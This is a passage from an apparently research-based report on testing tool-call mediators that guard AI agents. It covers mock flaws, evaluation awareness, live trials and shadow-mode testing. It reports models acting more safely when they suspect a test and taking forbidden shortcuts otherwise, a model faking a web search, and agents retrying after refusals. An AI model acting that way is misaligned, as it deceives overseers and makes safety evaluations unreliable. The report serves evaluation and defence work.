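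The fault didn't cause the result. When Millstone and colleagues removed all 116 trials and repeated the analysis, the reduction in failures was 40.5 points instead of 41.2, and the gains in safe and useful work were 21.4 and 18.2 points instead of 21.8 and 19.1.

But excluding trials doesn't show how OBPE would have performed in them on a working mock. The excluded trials also probably had the more complicated queries, where joining two filters correctly is hardest. A live backend with the same fault would break one of the conditions for OBPE's guarantees. Millstone and colleagues say their production connectors refuse such queries, but they don't offer this as evidence.

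### Agents that recognise a test

All of these experiments assume that an agent behaves the same on mocked tools as on real ones, but current models can often tell the difference. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations. The format often revealed that a record came from a test, for example through a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

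A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it during the task, and it may also think about it without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models could be used to tell test prompts from ordinary ones well above chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. So if the shop searches its agent's output for the word "test" and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the agent was unaware of being tested.

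An agent that recognises a test can look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% without the sentence and 53% with it). The comparison covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also acted unsafely less often in episodes in which it suspected a test (24%) than in the rest (39%).

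A test can also make an agent look worse than it is in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. Models that correctly guessed what the test measured passed 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it measured resistance to planted instructions passed 22.8%. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones. Still, the shop can't just assume that its agent will behave a little worse in real use and add a safety margin.

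This uncertainty affects the agent and the mediator differently. The expected number of harmful effects is

**Σ w(c) × a(c)**

where the sum covers all harmful calls, w(c) is how often the agent writes call c, and a(c) is 1 if the mediator lets that call through and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that suspects a test may change w. A deterministic mediator works out a from the call, the policy and stored facts such as the running total of refunds, so the agent's suspicion has no influence on it.

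Some of OBPE's results depend on how agents behaved, and others depend on code. The 57.6% failure rate without OBPE describes how prompted agents behaved with mocked tools, and it could be higher or lower in real use. The 41.2-point reduction and the figures for fulfilled tasks depend on that rate. Removed fields never reached the model, and that result depends on code.

The separation isn't complete, because w also determines which calls the mediator receives. If a wary agent never tries an unusual refund during the test, a gap in the refund policy goes undetected. Prepared calls solve this, since a script can send the unusual refund whether or not the agent is wary. And where the mediator is itself a language model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, it might recognise a planted command as a test, which may change a as well.

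Better mocks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, asked models to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one simulated by a language model and one from real use. If the two were indistinguishable, models would pick the simulated one half the time. It was chosen 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1% with GPT-5.5. When the simulator revised every step using criticism from the model under test, these rates rose to 26% and 6%.

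Williams and colleagues got much closer with recorded material. They simulated tool responses for coding work by OpenAI's own staff and asked GPT-5.4 to tell the simulated final turns from real ones. When the simulator had no extra resources, its turn passed as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when it had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The shop could reproduce most of this setup with old order lookups and their results. Read-only access to live services would make real customer records reachable again, so only the simulator should have it.

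### Evidence from live systems

A realistic-looking mock can still produce a poor forecast. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, then checked those predictions. Their largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. Their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and less from changes in what users asked.

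Millstone and colleagues built their connectors by hand from the published interfaces of Jira and ServiceNow and tested them on their own mocks, so the tests wouldn't reveal a mistake that was in both the connectors and the mocks. The mocks also left out formatted text, nested records and data from several customers, any of which could hide a field from a policy.

Published trials outside such mocks are few and small. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), a mediator called PACT, which checks where each argument came from, ran for seven days. It handled 280 calls to 15 tools, blocking all 13 attacks and allowing all 267 harmless calls. Setting up its rules took 75 minutes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a real model sent calls through a running mediator over the Model Context Protocol. The model attempted to use a dangerous tool in all four cases, and the mediator blocked every attempt.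 The author did not carry out a full destructive run on an unprotected machine because it would have caused real harm.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports on a live agent that followed real instructions for installing add-ons, with every permitted command running in a disposable container. The mediator held or blocked all 23 installations. An earlier version of the experiment used a crude mock that didn't really run commands, which hid most of the behaviour the mediator was meant to control. Only 4 of 54 agents attempted the risky action, probably because they used up their turns checking whether their tools worked.

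The method used for the 48 attacks gives these limits:

| Trial | Attacks or risky calls stopped | Block rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* | 13 of 13 | 75% |
| *aiAuthZ* | 4 of 4 | 40% |
| *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* | 23 of 23 | 85% |

PACT's record on harmless calls is more informative. It raised no false alarms in 267 calls, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 1.4% if the week was typical. The week may not have been typical, because nearly one call in twenty was an attack, far more than most businesses would expect. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* also warns against treating the week as a comprehensive field trial.

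According to *ToolContractGate* (2026), a proper study would first replay real, redacted tool calls that independent reviewers had labelled as safe or unsafe. Researchers would then run the mediator in shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked but lets the calls go ahead. Repeating test cases can't replace these steps. *ToolContractGate*'s own 900 records come from 45 constructed cases, only ten of them safe, and the paper says they don't represent 900 independent pieces of work.

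The shop could do the same on a small scale by running new rules in shadow for a month, keeping its existing refund limits on, and having someone check each call the rules would have blocked. If 1,000 harmless calls produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.4%.

Shadow running can't show what the agent does after a refusal, because the agent never receives one. *Permission Denied* (2026) suggests that this matters. Under a strict security policy, 675 of 2,051 trials with coding agents were blocked at least once. Agents whose network connections failed kept trying, averaging 10.5 refusals per affected trial. On tasks that the policy affected, failed trials contained 2.7 times as many blocks as successful ones, although the blocks may not have caused the failures. To find out whether its agent gives up, retries or looks for a workaround, the shop has to switch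 on the new rules, perhaps first for one member of staff and refunds below 20 euros.
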